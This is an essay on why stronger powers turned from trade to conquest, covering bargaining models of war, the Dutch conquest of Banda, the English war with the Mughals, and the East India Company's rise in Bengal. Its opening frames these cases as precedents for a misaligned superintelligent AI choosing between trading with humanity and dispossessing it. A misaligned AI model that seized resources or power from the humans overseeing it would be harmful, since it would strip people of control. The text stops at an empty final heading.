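# Historical shifts from trade to conquest between unequal powers

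## The choice between trading with a weaker party and taking from it

Between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, European states, settlers and chartered companies traded with many peoples in Asia, Africa, the Americas and the Pacific whom they could, sooner or later, have beaten in war. Chartered companies were private firms with a trading monopoly from their home state and often the right to make war and treaties. Europeans bought from these peoples for decades, in some places for two centuries, and then in many cases took their land, revenue or self-rule. The English East India Company bought cloth in Bengal for generations before it collected the province's taxes. The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Indigenous hunters for two hundred years before Canada acquired the territory. Siam, by contrast, traded with the same European powers and kept its own government.

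Why would a party strong enough to take what it wants keep paying for it, and what makes it stop? Economists have written far more about trade than about taking. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that the main tradition of economics covers only one way of making a living, producing useful things, and leaves out the other, taking what others have produced.

People who study artificial intelligence ask the same question about the future. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* likens a superintelligent system of this kind to the European powers that partitioned Africa. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats such a system's behaviour as a choice between trading with humans and stealing from them, and argues that catastrophe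 is not inevitable. No one has yet seen an AI stronger than all of humanity make that choice, so both hopeful and fearful writers draw on the history of unequal human powers.

### Four words that overlap

Trade is exchange that either side can refuse without being attacked for it. Expropriation is taking property without paying what its owner would freely accept. It can be partial. For example, a buyer who uses soldiers to make a weaver sell at half the market price has expropriated the other half. Dispossession is taking land, revenue or self-rule from a people, by war or by an agreement made under threat. Conquest is replacing a people's own government with rule by an outside power, through force or the threat of it. Every conquest involves dispossession, but a people can be dispossessed without being conquered, as when a treaty made under threat takes most of their land but leaves their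 government in place.

Most of the historical cases mix trading and taking. *Trade in the Shadow of Power* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2011) quotes a governor-general of the Dutch East India Company who told his directors that "we cannot make war without trade nor trade without war". Guns protected the cargo and could also push down the price. The useful question about a given year is therefore usually how much of the exchange rested on force, and whether that share was growing.

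### Five quantities

Whether a stronger party gains by turning from trade to force depends on the gain from continued trade, the value of what it can seize, the losses from using force, the reactions of third parties, and whether the person who decides bears the losses. The stronger party can lose lives, money and trade by using force, and third parties' reactions can either add to these losses or make seizure more attractive.

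Suppose trade brings the stronger party 10 a year, and that party values each year's gains at 0.9 times those of the year before. Trade is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100. Seizure would bring 15 a year, worth 150 by the same sum, but would first require a war that costs 60. That leaves 90, so the stronger party keeps trading. If the war cost 40, seizure would leave 110 and the stronger party would attack, even though trade was worth as much as before. Economists who study the American frontier call this the choice to raid or trade.

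The break-even cost of war here is 50, which is the extra 5 a year from seizure divided by 0.1. A more patient conqueror would pay more, because it pays for the war once and collects the revenue every year. If it valued each year at 0.95 of the one before, the break-even cost would rise to 100. Patience therefore favors conquest here, whereas the familiar idea that a long future keeps people honest assumes that the victim will be around to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot restrain them, because the one who wrongly trusts the other may be dead and unable to retaliate.

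A low yield from conquest protects the weaker side in this calculation. If conquest made the people who produce the goods flee, die or stop working, and the yield fell below 10 a year, a war would not be worth fighting, however few resources it took.

Third parties can tip the choice toward trade or war. If an ally of the weaker side would respond to an attack by cutting off 20 worth of other business, the war costing 40 would cost 60, and trade is again the better choice. A rival about to seize the same territory makes war more attractive. If the rival will move in next year, holding back earns only one year of trade, worth 10 instead of 100, and even the expensive war looks worthwhile.

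All of this assumes that whoever decides on war also pays for it, which was often not the case. In the example of the war costing 60, the company as a whole would end up 10 worse off than if it had kept trading. But a governor on the spot makes 1 a year from the trade, would make 3 a year from running the conquered district, and pays none of the cost of the war. For him, trade is worth 10 in total and conquest is worth 30. Officers, traders and settlers in his position are local agents, meaning people far from the central authority who can start conflicts whose costs others bear. Fearon left such cases out of his theory, which treats each state as a single rational actor, but he thought them very important in practice.

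### The bargaining model of war

Besides keeping the old terms or going to war, the stronger party can demand better terms and threaten war if it does not get them. Political scientists analyse such demands with the bargaining model of war.

Fearon asked why wars happen, since two sides that foresee a war's likely outcome should be able to agree on something close to it and share what the fighting would have destroyed. In his example, two people are dividing $100, and either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, then A prefers peace if it gets more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers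 peace if A gets less than *p* + *b*. As long as war costs anything, some divisions satisfy both conditions. Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

If the stronger side has a 0.9 probability of winning a prize worth 100, and each side loses 15 by fighting regardless of who wins, the stronger side expects 90 − 15 = 75 from war. It therefore accepts any peace that gives it at least 75. The weaker side expects 10 − 15 = −5, so it would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Both sides would accept a peace that gives the stronger side between 75 and 100. If the stronger side's probability of winning rises to 0.99 and each side's loss from fighting falls to 2, the stronger side demands at least 97, and the weaker side can keep at most 3.

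Peace can last while the weaker side loses almost everything, so a long peace between unequal powers is poor evidence that the weaker one is doing well. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) showed why in a model with a single round of bargaining. If both sides know the odds and fighting is costly, giving way is better than fighting however much the other side demands, because the side that gives way keeps what the war would have destroyed. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI systems of roughly human power, but remarks that it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills, since the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

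A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. Two merchants in a town with courts would each go home with what they brought, but the unequal powers above would go to war. If the prize of 100 is the weaker side's own land, it held all 100 before the stronger side arrived, and its disagreement point is now −5. Its leaders may be wise to sign a treaty that leaves it 20, even though it would still be 80 worse off than if the two peoples had never met. A signed treaty is therefore little evidence of whether the people who signed it gained from contact.

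### The commitment problem

If a better bargain always exists, actual wars need explaining. Fearon thought two explanations held up best.

One reason the two sides may fail to agree is that each has private information and a reason to misstate it. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each demands $80, and no split satisfies both. Russian leaders refused Japan serious concessions in 1903 because they felt almost certain of victory. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even, but Japan could not show the Russians why without revealing its plans. A weak people may even fight a war it expects to lose, to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

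The commitment problem matters more for these histories. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose a piece of land yields 10 a year and each year's yield counts for 0.9 as much as the previous year's, so the land is worth 100 in total. This year the two sides have even odds in a war that would cost each of them 15, so war is worth 35 to each. An equal split is worth 50 to each, so both would prefer it to war. But suppose new settlers and guns will raise one side's chance of winning to 0.9 by next year. From then on it can get 75 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves at most 25 for the declining side. The most the rising side can credibly offer today is all of this year's yield, 10, plus that 25 from next year on, which is worth 22.5 today, for a total of 32.5. The declining side therefore attacks now, because war is worth 35 to it.

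Both sides would have preferred the equal split, and neither has misread the other. The rising side may sincerely intend to be generous, but nothing will hold it to that intention once it can do better. In Fearon's account, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear a future attack.

Powell showed that the bargain breaks down when power shifts by a large amount quickly. If the rising side's chance of winning rose only from 0.5 to 0.52, it could credibly promise to leave the other side 63 next year, and there would be no reason to fight. But if the same small shift happened every year for twenty years, the rising side's chance would reach 0.9 without a battle, and the weaker side would be left with 25 or less. A people that loses power this slowly may never reach a year in which it would do better by fighting.

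Powell also thought that private information explained too little. Britain fought because it became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wars come from not knowing the opponent.

Bargains over land are especially fragile because land is a source of strength, so each concession weakens the side that makes it in the next round. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, and on Fearon's reading a main reason was that the Finns could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. A people deciding whether to sell one valley to settlers faces the same difficulty. An authority above both sides could remove the difficulty by enforcing the terms, but colonial powers and the peoples they dealt with seldom had a court above them both. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose contract and property rights for AI systems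 partly because enforceable agreements would address this kind of problem.

### Dependence and leverage

A stronger party may still keep its agreement with a weaker one if it would lose by breaking it. Its dependence is how much it would lose if the weaker party stopped supplying goods, labour or knowledge. Leverage lets the weaker party demand good terms, and comes from that dependence or from the power to harm the stronger party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly divides human influence over AI into the resources humans supply and the harm they can do.

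A buyer's dependence on a supplier is what it would lose if the trade ended, which can be much less than the trade is worth. A buyer who earns 10 a year from one supplier, and could earn 9 from another, would lose only 1 a year if it fell out with the first. The supplier loses leverage whenever the buyer finds a substitute, learns to make the goods or stops wanting them, even if the supplier is no weaker militarily.

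The smaller party tends to be more dependent on trade. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, modelled two countries that trade now and may fight later. As the gap in size widens, the larger country gains less from trade and the smaller country gains more, and the smaller one puts a larger share of its gain into arms. If the gap is wide enough, the larger country prefers not to trade. One of their historical illustrations is Japan, which imported 90 per cent of the petroleum it consumed between 1937 and 1940, while the United States, far less dependent on Japan, gradually tightened its sanctions. The result suggests that a much smaller country should not expect its trade to protect it, but it does not show that the larger country would choose conquest, because in the model the larger country can only stop trading before any conflict.

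Dependence can also lead the stronger party to use force. Fearon interpreted the 1991 war over Kuwait as an effort to stop Iraq from gaining leverage through American reliance on oil. The risk of force depends largely on what the stronger party needs. It has a reason to keep a people alive and willing if it needs their skill, but if it needs what grows on their land or lies under it, it has a reason to take the land, and the people may be an obstacle to that.

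### What comparative advantage proves

The best-known argument that the strong gain from trading with the weak is the theorem of comparative advantage. According to this theorem, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

The classic numbers come from the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In England a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal the same quantities take 90 and 80. On the usual textbook reading, Portugal is better at making both. Without trade, England needs 220 men to have one unit of each and Portugal needs 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, England needs 200 men and Portugal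 160. To make a unit of cloth at home, Portugal gives up 1.125 units of wine and England gives up about 0.83. Any rate of exchange between those figures leaves both better off than they would be with no contact.

The only alternative to trade in that comparison is no contact. If Portugal had an army that could seize a unit of English cloth each year, it would need only the 80 men who make its own unit of wine. Compared with isolation, plunder would save it the labour of 90 men a year, while trade saves 10. Portugal would therefore prefer plunder unless the army took more than the labour of 80 men a year to maintain. The theorem does not address how much labour the army would take. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage leads a stronger AI to trade only where guarantees already protect the weaker side.

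When goods can be seized, producing the more valuable one can become a disadvantage. *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, by Garfinkel and colleagues, adds guns to the cloth-and-wine model of trade. Suppose the two countries have equal resources and consumers spend three quarters of their income on cloth. If property is perfectly secure, neither country arms, and the cloth-maker ends up with 75 per cent of everything the two consume. If everything can be seized and each country's share is set by its share of the guns, the cloth-maker ends up with about 41 per cent. It gives up more than the wine-maker for each worker it moves to making guns, so it arms less and keeps less.

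Ricardo himself saw another limit, which was that his two countries trade because their people and capital mostly stay at home. He granted that English capitalists and consumers would do better still if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and both the cloth and the wine were made there. He thought this didn't happen because people were reluctant to leave their own country and live under strange laws. A stronger people that was willing to move, and could bring its own laws, had options other than buying what the land produced or going without.

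## Early force by trading companies in the Banda Islands and Mughal India, 1609–1690

The English East India Company received its charter on 31 December 1600, and the Dutch East India Company began in 1602. Both started as buyers of spices, and before 1700 both had gone to war with peoples they bought from. In 1621 the Dutch company conquered the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, and killed, enslaved or drove out nearly everyone who lived there. In 1686 the English company attacked the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and had to pay a fine to get its trade back.

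### Why merchants carried guns

The Dutch and English East India companies were chartered, as the Hudson's Bay Company in Canada later was. Private investors funded them, and the state gave them the authority to make war. Their monopolies bound only merchants from their own country. Dutch commanders in Asia carried commissions from Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch Republic's military leader, and claimed conquered land partly in his name. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, calls it a truism that the two companies acted as both businesses and states.

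The trading companies armed themselves partly because of other Europeans. The Portuguese had reached these seas a century earlier, and in 1612 and 1615 English ships had to fight Portuguese ships off the coast of western India to trade there. The companies also needed guns to keep other buyers out of ports where they wanted a monopoly. In April 1608, when a truce with Spain and Portugal was in prospect, the Dutch directors told their commander Pieter Verhoef to build forts "with the consent of the Indians" in the main places where he made alliances. A fort proved possession, and the directors expected it to bring exclusive trading rights.

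Forts and soldiers were expensive, and the English company long regarded them as a mistake. Sir Thomas Roe, who represented England at the Mughal court from 1615 to 1618, thought garrisons had impoverished the Portuguese. Robins (2012) recounts in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that Roe advised the company to seek its profit "at sea and in quiett trade". In 1681 the directors still wrote that all war was against the company's interest, but five years later they were at war.

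### The nutmeg contracts

Banda is a group of small volcanic islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java. In 1600 it was the world's only source of nutmeg and mace, a spice made from the covering of the nutmeg seed. Its people were experienced merchants. *Spice War* (Mostert 2023) describes them sailing their own ships to Java and Melaka and acting as middlemen for cloves from islands further north. They imported much of their food, including sago from neighbouring islands and rice from Java, and had largely given up growing their own. Their leaders, the *orangkaya*, had grown rich from trade and governed through federations of villages that often quarrelled. The Portuguese, who first came in 1512, bought nutmeg on the same footing as Javanese merchants.

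The Dutch wanted to be the only buyer of spices. According to the commentary on the *1616 Treaty between the Company and the Bandanese*, they usually offered a ruler protection against Portugal and Spain and asked for the whole spice crop in return. Once the company had a contract, it could treat any sale to someone else as a breach and answer it with force.

Verhoef reached Banda in April 1609 with orders to make such an agreement. The islanders let him build a fort on the island of Nera because they feared what he would do if they refused. A month after work began, they invited him to negotiate, persuaded him to leave his guards behind, and killed him in an ambush. His successor declared war, and in August he obtained a treaty that obliged the Bandanese to sell their entire harvest to the company. They could buy rice from Javanese merchants only with the Dutch governor's permission, and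 the merchants had to anchor beside the Dutch fort and hand over any spices they had bought. A second contract, in May 1616, banned sales to the English, French, Javanese, Malays and anyone else.

The Bandanese kept selling to others anyway. The leaders of the islands of Ai and Run had not signed the 1609 treaty, and those who did sign had done so under threat. The contracts also threatened the islanders' food supply. If a single buyer took all the nutmeg and decided which rice ships could land, the islanders would have almost no leverage. They had reason to fear losing their other visitors, since people starved in 1614 when bad winds kept English ships and Javanese junks away.

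English merchants offered the islanders help against the Dutch but demanded a lot in return. In 1610 one captain promised that an English fleet would come to free the islands, which set off another revolt. In December 1616 the people of Run promised the English company all their spices for ever and surrendered their island to King James I in exchange for his protection. Van Ittersum shows that they got far less help than they needed. The Dutch took each sale to an outsider as further proof that the Bandanese could not keep an agreement.

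### The conquest of 1621

In 1615, a year before the second contract, the Dutch directors told Jan Pieterszoon Coen that they thought it wise to conquer the Bandanese, kill or drive off their leaders and "re-populate the land with heathens". Berends (2020), in *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's*, quotes the letter in discussing a long argument over whether Coen acted on his own. The letter is strong evidence that he did not. Coen had visited Banda as a junior merchant the year Verhoef died, and by 1621 he was governor-general, the company's chief officer in Asia.

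Coen arrived in February 1621 with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. The English were no longer much of an obstacle. A 1619 agreement entitled their company to a third of the spice trade if it paid a third of the costs, but it could not raise the money. Coen took Great Banda, the main nutmeg island, and had the *orangkaya* tortured and beheaded. He shipped nearly 800 of their relatives, including old people and children, as slaves to the Dutch company's headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta.

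The usual estimate is about 15,000 people on the islands before the conquest and about 1,000 afterwards. The first number is rough, and the difference includes people who escaped as well as those who died. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, most of those who died had fled into the mountains, where hunger and hardship killed them, and an unknown number left by boat. Berends cites one historian who thinks very few escaped and another who infers from a revival of Bandanese pottery on the Kai Islands that many did. Sources also differ on whether Coen executed 44 or 48 chiefs.

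Some Dutchmen were appalled at the time. A 1622 report criticised the beheadings and warned that the affair would give the company a bad name, but the company kept the islands.

### Replacing the growers

After Coen's men had emptied the islands, the company divided the nutmeg groves into 68 plots, called *perken*, and assigned them to Europeans, many of them its former soldiers. It kept ownership of the land, supplied the planters with slaves from all over Asia, and bought the whole crop at a fixed price. Each plot typically had about 25 slaves. Miske (2023), in *Between mercantile and agrarian capitalism*, finds the case unusual because a trading company had taken direct control of farming.

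By 1638 the islands had about 2,200 slaves, roughly two thirds of the population. That implies a total of some 3,300 people, a little over a fifth of the number before the conquest but enough to keep the company in business. In 1641 it shipped home about 386,000 pounds of nutmeg and 164,000 pounds of mace. Conditions on the plots were so deadly that the planters needed new slaves every year, yet the system lasted until the second half of the nineteenth century.

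Banda therefore shows that a conqueror can destroy its suppliers and still profit only if the source of the wealth remains and someone else can work it at a price the conqueror will pay. The directors had thought about this in advance, since they had already mentioned repopulating the islands in their letter of 1615.

The company did not replace the Bandanese completely. Winn (2010), in *Slavery and cultural creativity in the Banda Islands*, points out that it deliberately spread enslaved Bandanese around the islands because they knew how to grow nutmeg under taller shade trees. *Colonisation and Cultivation* (2026) argues that growing methods changed little under the Dutch and that productivity stagnated or fell, whereas most historians have thought that the Dutch intensified production. If the paper is right, the company gained from owning the only supply, which let it accept a worse harvest.

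### The English company's war with the Mughals

After the Dutch pushed them out of the spice trade, the English turned to Indian cotton and silk. They traded from Surat, a Mughal port on the west coast, from their own enclaves at Madras and Bombay, and increasingly from Bengal. Sir Josiah Child, a London financier who had made his first fortune supplying the navy, became the English East India Company's largest shareholder in 1679 and was its governor or deputy governor throughout the 1680s. He admired the Dutch and believed, much as Coen had, that "profit and power must go together".

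Child had some real grievances. In 1680 the governor of Bengal imposed duties of 5 per cent on imported bullion and 3.5 per cent on exports, although the company was supposed to trade duty-free. Officials at Surat also wanted to raise the rate. Raids by the Marathas, a Hindu power at war with the empire, had made the west coast dangerous, and the company's own governor of Bombay had told his superiors to trade "with your sword in your hands". In Bengal the company had no fort to retreat to. Child wanted fortified ports under the company's sole authority, which would have deprived Mughal officials of customs revenue and control of the coast.

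In January 1686 he approved an expedition to Bengal of ten ships and six companies of infantry. The expedition lost three ships on the way, and no officer above the rank of lieutenant sailed with the troops, so merchants took command. They had orders to seize and fortify the port of Chittagong, but instead they captured Hugli, a river town well within reach of the Mughal viceroy's army, and stayed there to negotiate.

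In History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, Bruce Lenman explains why the English campaign in Bengal failed. The core of the viceroy's army was cavalry. The English soldiers had slow-loading matchlock muskets, too few pikemen to protect them while they reloaded, and no light field guns to break up a charge. They were driven out of Hugli and retreated to a swampy island, where fever killed most of the survivors. They did better at sea, where a blockade was costing the viceroy customs revenue, and a compromise seemed near. Then a Captain Heath arrived from England with fresh ships, bombarded another town, and took all the English in Bengal to Madras.

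In the west, Sir John Child, who commanded the company's forces and was no relation of Josiah, interfered with ships carrying pilgrims from Surat to Mecca. The emperor Aurangzeb was devout and had until then treated the war as a minor matter. A Mughal admiral landed at Bombay with 20,000 men and besieged the castle. The company lost 104 men killed and 116 to desertion before it gave in.

Aurangzeb restored the company's trade in February 1690. The company had to admit its guilt, pay 150,000 rupees (about £15,000), return the goods it had taken and accept the expulsion of Sir John Child, who had already died. John Vaux, the deputy governor of Bombay, collected the emperor's decree at Surat, and the Mughals then held him hostage until the company had met its obligations. *The Mission of George Weldon and Abraham Navarro* (Das, 1929) records that the English were dismayed when they had the decree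 translated and found that it fell short of what they thought they had agreed.

The terms were still mild. A second decree let the English coin their own bullion, kept duties on goods from the interior at the old rate and credited them with 80,000 rupees for their losses, as Das sets out. The fine came to about 2 per cent of the company's capital stock of £740,000. Although Aurangzeb was now the stronger party, he chose to go on trading, probably because the company had brought some 240 tonnes of silver to India between 1681 and 1685 and its ships could still harm Mughal commerce.

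The company returned to trading and in 1690 set up a new post in Bengal, on the site that became Calcutta. It began fortifying the post in 1696, and in 1698 it bought the rights of a *zamindar*, or landholder, over the surrounding villages. It thus got by permission and purchase much of what it had failed to take by force. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, puts its garrisons before the 1740s at only a few hundred men in each of its three main ports.

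### What separates the two cases

The English lost despite their ambition. In December 1687 Josiah Child told his officers at Madras to build up enough civil and military power, and enough revenue, to found an "English dominion in India for all time to come". That was seventy years before Robert Clive's victory at Plassey opened the way to company rule in Bengal. Lenman doubts that either Child or Clive set out to govern the province directly. He thinks both wanted military and commercial ascendancy, and that the difference between their times lay in English military capacity and the cohesion of the Mughal Empire. But the company's wish to use force was not constant. Marshall finds that the directors of the mid-eighteenth century opposed territorial conquest because they could not see how it would be profitable.

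The gains from trade do little to explain who attacked. The English company went to war near the peak of its prosperity. Its shares had risen from £60–70 in 1664 to £300 in 1680, and it paid a dividend of 50 per cent in 1680 and again in 1682. Child saw trade as a contest over a fixed stock of wealth, so he thought a profitable trade was worth fighting for. The Dutch could also have traded peacefully in Banda, but they would have had to share the trade with every other buyer.

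The territory the Dutch could seize in the Banda Islands was exceptionally valuable for its size. They grew the world's supply of nutmeg on three islands with a combined area of 46 square kilometres, and in 1641 they sold it for 53 times what they had paid, compared with 2.7 times for pepper. Those mark-ups leave out the cost of ships and garrisons, so the profit was smaller. Bengal's wealth, by contrast, lay in the taxes and labour of a large province. Its taxes made it tempting to seize but also helped to defend it. *XV. Aurangzeb* describes Bengal's revenues as the mainstay of the emperor's army.

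Force was far harder to use against the Mughals than in the Banda Islands. Coen's thousand soldiers faced a divided population of about 15,000 that could not feed itself, while in Bombay alone the English faced an army larger than Banda's whole population. This is the clearest contrast between the cases. It explains the results better than the decisions, because Child attacked despite the difficulty. An opponent's strength deters only those who know about it, and the Mughals had to demonstrate theirs to the English.

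The English made things worse for the Bandanese by encouraging them to resist without protecting them, and by giving the Dutch a reason to act before a rival could gain a foothold. During Child's war, the Mughals were fighting other enemies but still had troops to spare for Bombay. The most serious reaction to that war came in England, where merchants outside the company pressed Parliament to end its monopoly after Child's patron, James II, lost his throne in 1688.

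Company leaders in Europe backed both wars, rather than officers starting them on their own. The Dutch directors had called for conquest six years before Coen carried it out. Josiah Child sent the troops from London, while the council at Madras urged its superiors in London to stop fighting. Those who chose war had money at stake, but not their lives. Robins records another 50 per cent dividend in 1689, the year of the siege of Bombay.

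Comparing the two cases therefore comes close to isolating the cost of force as the reason one company won and the other lost, though the English were also badly led. It can't show whether it mattered how easily the producers could be replaced, because the English were never in a position to replace anyone and had no plan to. Comparing Banda with the Dutch company's other conquests is more useful for that question, because the conqueror is the same. On Java, a far larger island, the company made the princes pay tribute and left their subjects in place, and Berends notes that it remade no other society as completely as Banda's. A few thousand slaves could work Banda's groves, but no company could have shipped in a new population for Java, or for Bengal, where the goods it wanted were made by skilled weavers whom a conqueror would have had to keep working.

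## The East India Company becomes ruler of Bengal, 1740–1793

In 1740 the English East India Company was one of several large buyers of Bengal's cloth. By 1793 it collected the province's taxes, ran its courts and commanded its army. Conquest also let it dictate the prices it paid weavers for their cloth.

### Silver for cloth

Bengal was still formally a Mughal province, but the empire had broken up after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and the provincial governor, called the nawab, was in practice an independent ruler. The Company's settlements at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay each had their own governor and council. A Mughal grant of 1717 let the Company trade in Bengal free of customs duties for a small yearly payment.

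Europe made little that Indians wanted to buy, so the Company paid mostly in silver, shipping out as much as £680,000 of it in some years. Prakash, in *Textile Manufacturing and Trade Without and With Coercion*, values the goods it sent home from Asia in 1738–1740 at 7.6 million Dutch guilders a year, or about £630,000. Four fifths of this was textiles and raw silk. Indian rulers liked the arrangement because it brought them customs revenue and supplied silver for coins, which India needed because it mined almost none. Europeans and Indian officials sometimes fought, but both tried to keep the fighting small, since Europeans could win at sea but expected to lose on land.

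The Company rarely dealt with weavers directly. It advanced money to Indian merchants, who advanced part of it to weavers. The weavers bought their own yarn and wove it on their own looms. A weaver in debt to a merchant had limited freedom, but competition among buyers helped the weavers. Prakash, in *From market-determined to coercion-based*, cites a 1700 report by Dutch traders that there were now so many buyers that nobody could force the weavers to do anything, and they wove whatever paid best. In 1709 some merchants refused new Dutch contracts until the Dutch agreed to stop docking the price for small differences in quality.

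The Company paid its employees low salaries and let them trade on their own account within Asia. Marshall finds that the Company's own exports from India stayed near their 1720s level while this private trade grew quickly, largely on money borrowed from Indians, and took over much of India's most profitable shipping. In Bengal the employees also traded inland, claiming the Company's customs exemption for their own goods and interfering in trades over which the nawab had granted monopolies. Europeans thought Calcutta had more than 100,000 people by mid-century. That is probably a great exaggeration, but the city was clearly rich and growing, and the nawab could not reach its wealth.

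### An army at Madras

Britain and France went to war at sea in 1744, and two years later their companies were fighting on land in south-east India. The French were the first to see that an army could earn money there. From 1749 they supplied troops under French officers to the rulers of Arcot and Hyderabad, whose thrones were in dispute, and received large grants of tax revenue in return. The British hired out troops to a rival claimant at Arcot, Muhammad Ali, on similar terms. Private Englishmen also lent him money and repaid themselves out of his taxes when they could.

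Until then, the Company's small garrisons had only guarded its ports. It now recruited more Europeans, drilled Indian infantry known as sepoys, and learned to march and supply an army far inland. The British government sent its own warships and regiments. The fighting in the south ended in 1761 with the French defeated and Muhammad Ali ruling Arcot as the Company's client.

Calcutta took no part in these wars. Welsch (2010) argues in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword* that the Company's settlements had become quite different institutions by the 1750s because each had adapted to the Indian states around it. Madras had an experienced army stuck in indecisive wars, while Calcutta had a flourishing trade and a crumbling fort. Alivardi Khan, the nawab of Bengal from 1740 to 1756, distrusted the Europeans but would not attack them. A court history records his warning that a war with them would be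 like a fire at sea, which nobody could put out.

### From Calcutta to Plassey

Alivardi's grandson Siraj ud-Daulah succeeded him in April 1756, aged twenty-three. He had several complaints against the English at Calcutta. They had been slow to acknowledge him, were strengthening their fort without his permission, abused their customs passes and were sheltering a man whose family he accused of embezzlement. They rejected his ultimatum, and in June he marched on the city.

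About 500 men defended Calcutta with about 250 muskets, many of them rusty. After two days of shelling, most of the garrison fled, including most of its officers. Those who stayed broke into the officers' quarters and drank the alcohol they found. The fort fell the next day. Many of the prisoners died overnight in a small cell that the British came to call the Black Hole.

Siraj does not seem to have thought that his power was declining when he attacked Calcutta. After his victory he told the Dutch that he could exterminate ten such nations as the English, and the events of that month gave him reason for confidence. The attack can look like a declining power's attempt to strike before its rival grew too strong, because Calcutta was growing fast and his grandfather had feared that the Europeans meant to take the whole coast.

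Company officials in Madras sent Robert Clive north with troops and a naval squadron. He retook Calcutta early in 1757, and in February the nawab signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges and promised compensation. The Company had recovered what it had gone to war for, but instead of returning to Madras, Clive captured the French post in Bengal and then joined a plot against the nawab.

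The other plotters included Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders, and the Jagat Seths, the bankers who managed the province's finances. The Company's soldiers would help Mir Jafar become nawab. In return he promised the Company 10 million rupees for its losses, about £1.25 million, or roughly two years' worth of its exports from Asia. He promised further sums to the inhabitants of Calcutta and to the army and navy.

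The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 2,000 sepoys and 900 Europeans. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, puts the nawab's army at 50,000 men, but a large part of them served under the conspirators and stood aside. An Indian historian whom Roy cites called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Siraj fled, and Mir Jafar's party killed him.

Historians still disagree about who was behind the deal. One group argues that Indian courtiers and bankers hired foreign troops to settle their own quarrel, as the princes of the south had been doing for years. Marshall contrasts them with a group led by Sushil Chaudhury, who argue that the British engineered the whole crisis for their own purposes. The terms are some evidence for the second view, since 10 million rupees is a lot to pay to hire 3,000 men. The first view better explains why such a small force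 was enough.

### Three nawabs and a treaty

The army and the navy each received about £275,000 to share out after Plassey. Clive took £234,000. Mir Jafar could not keep up with his debts, so in 1760 the Company's men in Calcutta replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave the Company the revenue of three districts.

Mir Kasim proved a more capable ruler than the Company's employees wanted. Their private trade had boomed since Plassey because no nawab could now restrain it, and they still insisted on trading inland without paying the duties that their Indian competitors paid. In 1763 Mir Kasim abolished the duties for everyone. This put Indian merchants on an equal footing with the employees, and the council at Calcutta treated it as a hostile act. The council restored Mir Jafar and drove Mir Kasim out of the province. He took with him treasure worth £3 million by the lowest estimate.

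Mir Qasim came back with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of Awadh, a large state to the west. In October 1764 they fought the Company's army of 5,300 sepoys, 850 Europeans and 20 field guns at Buxar. The Company won after very hard fighting, and no army in eastern India could then stand against it.

In the Treaty of Allahabad of August 1765, the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In exchange he was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year, about £325,000. The Company gained access to the taxes of some 20 million people. Marshall puts this revenue at about £3 million a year, while Bowen's *The Business of Empire* gives estimates of £2 million to £4 million. A nawab remained in office, and Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772, when the Company openly took over the work.

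### What London ordered

The directors had ordered none of this. When they sent troops to India in the 1740s, they told their employees to use them only for defence, and they constantly repeated warnings to stay out of Indian politics and acquire no territory. They doubted that conquest would pay, and as late as 1767 the Company's secretary assured the House of Commons that "it is commercial interest only we look for".

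The Company's men in India did not obey their orders. Letters took about six months each way, so the directors in London usually learned of a war after it was over. Governors and councils made the decisions together with military officers, who were no more cautious, and both groups had grown confident that small European-led armies could beat large Indian ones. In 1751 a freelance soldier told British ministers that 2,000 Europeans could overthrow the government of Bengal.

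But London's objections had limits. Nobody with power there proposed to give Bengal back, and the directors kept supplying the recruits who made disobedience possible. When the directors heard about the *diwani*, they told their employees to use every means to increase purchases of Indian goods. Shareholders and the government both demanded part of the new revenue, and they soon settled on about £200,000 a year in extra dividends and £400,000 a year for the Treasury.

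Ministers, for their part, supported the Company because they could not afford to let it fail. In 1756 the directors reminded them that the state collected four times as much in duties on Asian goods as shareholders received in dividends. The Company also helped manage the national debt. Once the Company's solvency depended on Bengal's taxes, the security of Bengal became a British national interest, and ministers would approve conquests they disliked if the alternative seemed to be losing what Britain already had.

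### Explaining the conquest

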